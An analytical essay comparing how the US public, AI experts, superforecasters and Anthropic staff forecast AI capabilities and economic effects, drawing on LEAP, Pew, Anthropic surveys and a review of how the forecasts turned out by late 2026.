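Forecasters can estimate the probability that an event happens by a given date, or the date by which that probability reaches a given level. Someone with settled beliefs would give consistent estimates, but few people have a probability in mind for every date. For example, a person might put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 30% because it sounds cautious, which implies a median after 2040, but name 2035 when asked for the year by which AGI is as likely as not.

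AI researchers show the same inconsistency. AI Impacts, a group that surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences, asks some respondents to name dates for set probabilities and the rest to give probabilities for set dates. The first group tends to give earlier forecasts. How the event is described matters even more. In the 2023 survey, the median dates for machines outperforming humans at every task and for the full automation of labour were 69 years apart. The two dates should have been close, because an occupation is made up of tasks and both questions were about feasibility rather than adoption.

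A "never" option can also move the median by decades. Suppose four people out of ten expect an event in 2030, two expect it in 2050 and four say it will never happen. The median is 2050 if the researchers count everyone and 2030 if they drop the people who said never. How many people choose "never" depends on the event. In Meikle's 2017 survey, few people chose it for scanning legal documents, but most did for founding a religion. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a poll for Elon University, found that 16% of Americans expected AI never to affect them significantly. Another 18% said it already heavily influenced their daily routine, and 45% expected it to within five years.

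Survey organisers can misread their own questions too. *Introducing LEAP*, a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, at first presented some answers about future scenarios as probabilities. The question had asked forecasters what share of the panel would later say that each scenario best matched events. A forecaster who is sure that 20% of the panel will choose rapid progress expects most of the panel to choose something else, so 20% is not the chance of rapid progress. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the error.

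### Anthropic's staff and the American public

The most detailed recent comparison is *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published on October 16. Anthropic asked the public and its own employees mostly the same questions. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults online in August, and 1,334 employees from every department answered an internal poll, according to a detailed Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026).

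The questions on ability covered eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Respondents estimated when AI could do each one as well as a skilled professional, regardless of whether anyone would use it for that. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about what it would be able to do next.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
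|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | More than half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (people who use AI at work) | 59% |
| What most expect US unemployment to be in 2030 | About 8% or lower (workers) | Above 12% |
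| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The unemployment figures come from IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese report on a Business Insider story. The Chinese report also gives the staff's median estimate that AI could do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030.

The 39% is the share of Americans with an opinion who expect such a discovery, not the probability they assign to it. Park reports that the researchers dropped "don't know" answers, which 12% to 21% of the public chose, depending on the question. If 15% chose "don't know" on the Nobel question, only about 33% of all adults surveyed said they expected a discovery by 2030. Employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

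Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, and the 39% rose to 44%. That is a large change for one month, and chance is unlikely to explain it with samples this large. The implied growth rate rose only from 5.4% to 5.6%. Both samples came from a panel that people volunteer to join, so they missed adults who don't use the internet. Weighting by age, education and income cannot fully correct for that.

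People's forecasts of how much of their own work AI will do depend on both their beliefs about AI and the jobs they have. A software engineer and a roofer could agree on everything AI will be able to do by 2030, and the engineer would still expect it to take over far more of his work than the roofer would of hers. IT之家 notes that Americans in skilled trades, production and transport expected AI to cover the least of their work, while those in technology, business and finance expected more. Everyone asked about a Nobel-level discovery was judging the same event, so the 52-point gap on that question is better evidence of a real disagreement about AI.

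Anthropic calculated the growth rates by putting each person's answers into an economic model. It did not ask people to forecast growth, and many of them might have rejected the rate calculated from their answers. The US economy grew by 2.2% in 2025, so even the public's answers imply that growth will more than double. In *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic says the typical respondent's answers imply an economy 10% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, and unemployment of around 5%.

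Beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap in implied growth. Two people who agree about which tasks AI can help with can still expect very different growth if they disagree about how much time it saves. If AI helps with half of a person's work and cuts those tasks to three-quarters of their usual time, the whole job takes 87.5% as long, and the person can produce about 14% more in the same hours. If it cuts them to a quarter of their usual time, the job takes 62.5% as long, and output rises by 60%.

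### Do they disagree about AI or about the economy?

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the public and the staff have had different experiences of what AI can do, but do not seem to disagree about how the labour market works. On this view, an American worker who adopted the staff's expectations of AI would also adopt their expectations about unemployment.

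That is plausible, but the correlation can't establish it, because gloomy people may give gloomy answers to both questions without connecting the two. The importance of time savings also complicates the idea that the groups disagree mainly about the future, since people were reporting how much time AI saves them today. Either group's reports could be wrong. The software developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

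Anthropic has an interest in how people read this comparison. Its chief economist, Peter McCrory, said it published the research because the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so what happens inside Anthropic may later happen elsewhere. Customers and investors who believe that have a reason to buy its products and shares. The employees also chose to work at a company founded on the expectation of powerful AI, and their pay and prospects depend on its success.

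Anthropic's staff have information that the public lacks, because they have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before release. A forecast of unemployment above 12% would also be poor advertising, since it gives voters a reason to restrict the company. The monthly US rate has been that high in only two months since 1948, both in the spring of 2020. Anthropic says that the answers are not its official forecast. In July, McCrory wrote that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year (Fortune, 2026). Both forecasts could be right, but only if unemployment rose by nearly eight points in about three years.

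### LEAP's three groups

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) makes a better comparison in some ways, because its 339 experts come from universities, policy institutes and many companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). LEAP also includes roughly 1,400 members of the public, whom the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes as "especially engaged". They may know more about AI than most people, so the gap between experts and the population as a whole could be larger than the gap within LEAP.

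The Forecasting Research Institute asked all three groups about AI's progress and effects in April and May 2026.

| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AI will complete 8-hour software tasks with 80% success (median) | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 (median) | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale (average) | 7.25 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
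| Expect AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 42% | 57.5% | 69.8% |

The public looks much more sceptical in the first row than in the second, although both concern the same measurement. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median member of the public expected 3 hours at the end of the year, which meant one doubling in a little over eight months. If the horizon kept doubling at that rate, it would reach 8 hours around the end of 2027. Even if it grew linearly, by 1.5 hours every eight months or so, it would reach 8 hours in the first half of 2029.

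Exponential growth bias therefore cannot be the whole reason that the public's median was 2037. A person who drew a straight line through the group's own short-term forecast would have given a date eight years earlier. Perhaps people expected progress to slow sharply, or perhaps they answered the question about a date with a general sense that such things are a long way off. The usual inconsistency between medians from separate questions can hardly account for an eight-year gap. The experts' forecasts had a smaller gap. A straight line through their short-term forecast reaches 8 hours in the second half of 2028, and they gave 2030. Only the superforecasters gave a date that matched the straight line through their own short-term forecast.

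The groups also differed in how much their expectations for 2040 had changed since the summer of 2025. Over nine months of rapid progress, the superforecasters' average on the ten-level scale had risen by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20. The public's had risen by only 0.07, even though this was an engaged group.

### An 80% that should be 18%

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares the public with experts across 68 LEAP forecasts. On questions about AI's abilities, the two groups agreed only 9% of the time. When they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. For example, experts' forecasts of 2030 scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, were 25 percentage points higher than the public's.

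One of the chapter's highlights wrongly states that experts expect generative AI to assist 80% of US work hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the public. The median expert forecast is 18%, according to both the abstract by Murphy and colleagues and a later passage in Stanford HAI's own chapter, where even the top tenth of expert predictions start at just over 40%. The gap between experts and the public is therefore 8 points, not the 70 implied by the highlight. The later passage also makes a smaller error by giving 18% for 2027 as well as 2030. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction-market page that quotes LEAP's results, gives 8% for 2027.

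Recent data make the experts' forecast of 18% look reasonable and the public's 10% look low. AI assisted about 4% of work hours in November 2024, and Todd puts the figure for the end of 2025 at 5.7%. If the share kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it would be around 13% at the end of 2030, while growth at the same percentage rate would take it past 25%. The experts' forecast falls between these two projections and the public's falls below both, although two measurements are weak evidence for a trend.

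On some questions, the public expected more than the experts did. It forecast higher electricity use by AI and gave a higher probability that AI would solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

### Expecting growth without jobs

Many surveys ask whether AI's effects will be good or bad, which is a separate question from how fast AI will improve. For example, someone who expects superintelligence next year may be terrified of it.

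Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compared the views of 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts in 2024. The experts had written or presented work for AI conferences. 73% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public. The gap was almost as wide for the economy (69% against 21%) and somewhat narrower for medical care (84% against 44%). Neither group expected AI to do much good for elections or personal relationships.

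Among the public, 64% expected fewer jobs overall, compared with 39% of the experts. But the experts were more pessimistic about truck drivers, with 62% expecting fewer jobs compared with 33% of the public. The experts may have been thinking of self-driving technology, while the public may have been thinking of the drivers they see on the road.

Pew found that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, said in an interview with Wiblin that the public is willing to use AI for daily chores but worries about what it does to society.

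Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reported an October 2026 CivicScience poll of more than 7,300 American adults. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 percentage points on whether AI will speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by 30 points on whether it will create more jobs.

The same article mentions an August survey in which more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. The share could be that high even if AI had displaced few workers. If AI had cost 0.3% of workers their jobs, and each person knew 100 workers chosen at random, about 26% of people would know at least one who had been affected. People may also blame AI for a layoff that had other causes. Knowing someone affected can make rare job losses seem common, which may help explain why expectations for jobs are so much gloomier than the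 employment figures.

American pessimism about AI is not universal. In an international survey by the polling firm Ipsos and Google, reported by Stanford HAI, 67% of Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs. In Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, India and several other countries, more than 60% expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed. In a separate Ipsos survey of 30 countries in spring 2025, over 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore thought AI would profoundly change their lives within three to five years. Almost everything known about how lay people interpret AI forecasts comes from the United States and Europe, where people are less enthusiastic about AI.

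### How the forecasts turned out

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened by October 2026 and found that most were too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate it.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
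| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average of all three LEAP groups) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Passed in the spring of 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
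| Large effects on economic output and employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None |

Todd's formal forecasts as a member of the LEAP panel were more bullish than most, so on the two benchmarks he missed, the typical expert, superforecaster and member of the public missed by more. The size of his FrontierMath error depends partly on the units. His forecast was 62 points too low with three months of the year left, but scores rise fastest in the middle of the range, so an error in timing there becomes a large error in points. Measured in time, he was a little over three years late, since he had expected 97% in 2030.

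Todd may also have erred in the other direction once. He predicted that the leading companies would have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, and he now thinks that may prove too high, although the outcome he expects is still within his original range. Todd chose which forecasts to review, and he had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he has some reason to emphasise how fast AI has moved. But he was mostly grading his own forecasts, and he marked himself down for being too cautious.

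An earlier tournament gave a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews predictions that experts and superforecasters made in 2022. Language models scored significantly higher than either group had predicted on three benchmarks, including one of competition maths. The superforecasters were further off than the experts on these benchmarks, although the two groups were about equally accurate across the tournament as a whole.

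Forecasts of slow change were right about the economy. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on output or employment by this point, and he finds none. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. According to Fortune, McCrory found that unemployment had not risen faster among people whose work Claude often automates than among people in less exposed jobs. Unemployment figures can miss some effects, for instance when young people who would once have found a first job stay in education instead. Still, these figures make it unlikely that AI had already replaced a large part of the workforce.

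### The famous problem

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. According to Todd, their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems.

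The 28-year gap somewhat overstates how wrong the researchers were, because a person whose median is 2054 might still give the event a 5% or 10% chance of happening by 2026. But few of them can have thought it likely. Todd himself had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. If the solution is confirmed, his forecast will have a squared error of 0.86, where 1 is the worst possible score.

He says he was wrong because he did not expect FrontierMath scores to rise so quickly, and because he thought AI would find it much harder to have new ideas than to solve difficult problems with known answers. That distinction is sensible, and many specialists relied on it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

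Between August and September 2025, LEAP (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public for the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. The wording again makes it difficult to compare this with the 2054 estimate from less than a year before, because helping a mathematician is much easier than solving the problem alone. The two surveys also asked different people. AI improved a good deal between the surveys, which may explain some of the apparent large shift.

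The public seems to have come closer than the experts on this question, since it gave the higher probability, though probably not because it had better information. Non-specialists may think of computers as good at maths and so see proving a famous theorem as a natural next step from doing arithmetic, whereas specialists know how little the two have in common.

### When specialists are too slow as well

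A lay forecast that turned out too low is weak evidence that the person misread a chart. The experts on LEAP's panel understand logarithmic axes, and many had followed these benchmarks for years, but most of them also predicted too little progress. Todd attributes his early errors mainly to the fact that nobody could tell, at the start of 2025, whether progress would continue at the previous year's faster pace or return to the older trend. He often chose a number halfway between the two. He says he also underestimated how much progress a small gain at a very low benchmark score can represent.

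LEAP's forecasts from the spring of 2026 fit his explanation. If the 80% horizon had kept doubling every six to seven months, as METR's long-run trend implied, it would have grown from 1.5 hours to about 3.7 hours by the end of the year. The three groups' median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours. Both the specialists and the public were therefore close to the long-run trend, although the more recent trend was faster.

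The misses in the table are also less independent than they look. Better training methods for problems with checkable answers raised scores in maths, programming and software tasks together, and some of the revenue came from selling the resulting tools to programmers. Anyone who underestimated this development would have forecast too low in several rows. A forecaster who was too low in all of those rows perhaps made only one or two mistakes, and could forecast too high if this kind of progress reaches a limit.

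This does not mean that the public reads AI progress as well as specialists do. The public's forecasts of when AI would complete long software tasks were seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters', and they did not follow from its own short-term forecasts. The public also revised its forecasts less. Superforecasters had done worst on AI in the 2022 tournament, yet by 2026 they expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did, with a median of 2047 if it arrives this century. Both the public and the superforecasters initially expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters seem to have learned more from their error. The public may not have heard about the results that changed the superforecasters' minds.

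It would still be a mistake to treat the experts' answer as the correct one. A researcher who did so would have counted a member of the public as accurate for giving a date closer to the 2024 survey's median of 2054 than to 2026. Disagreement between the public and experts doesn't show who is right. Only outcomes can show that, and so far they cover only a few years and mostly concern software, maths and revenue.

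This record also bears on the gap between what Anthropic's staff and the public expect. On AI's abilities, the people closest to the technology have been more accurate than outsiders, though they have expected advances a little too soon. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months takes between six and 18 months. Applied to the staff's forecasts for the end of 2030, the rule would put a Nobel-level discovery between then and 2039, although nobody has tested it over so long a period. On the economy, the forecasters who expected little change have been right so far. The growth of 17% a year calculated from the staff's answers with Anthropic's model would require businesses everywhere to adopt AI as quickly as Anthropic has. The staff's answers about what AI will be able to do therefore deserve more weight than that growth rate.
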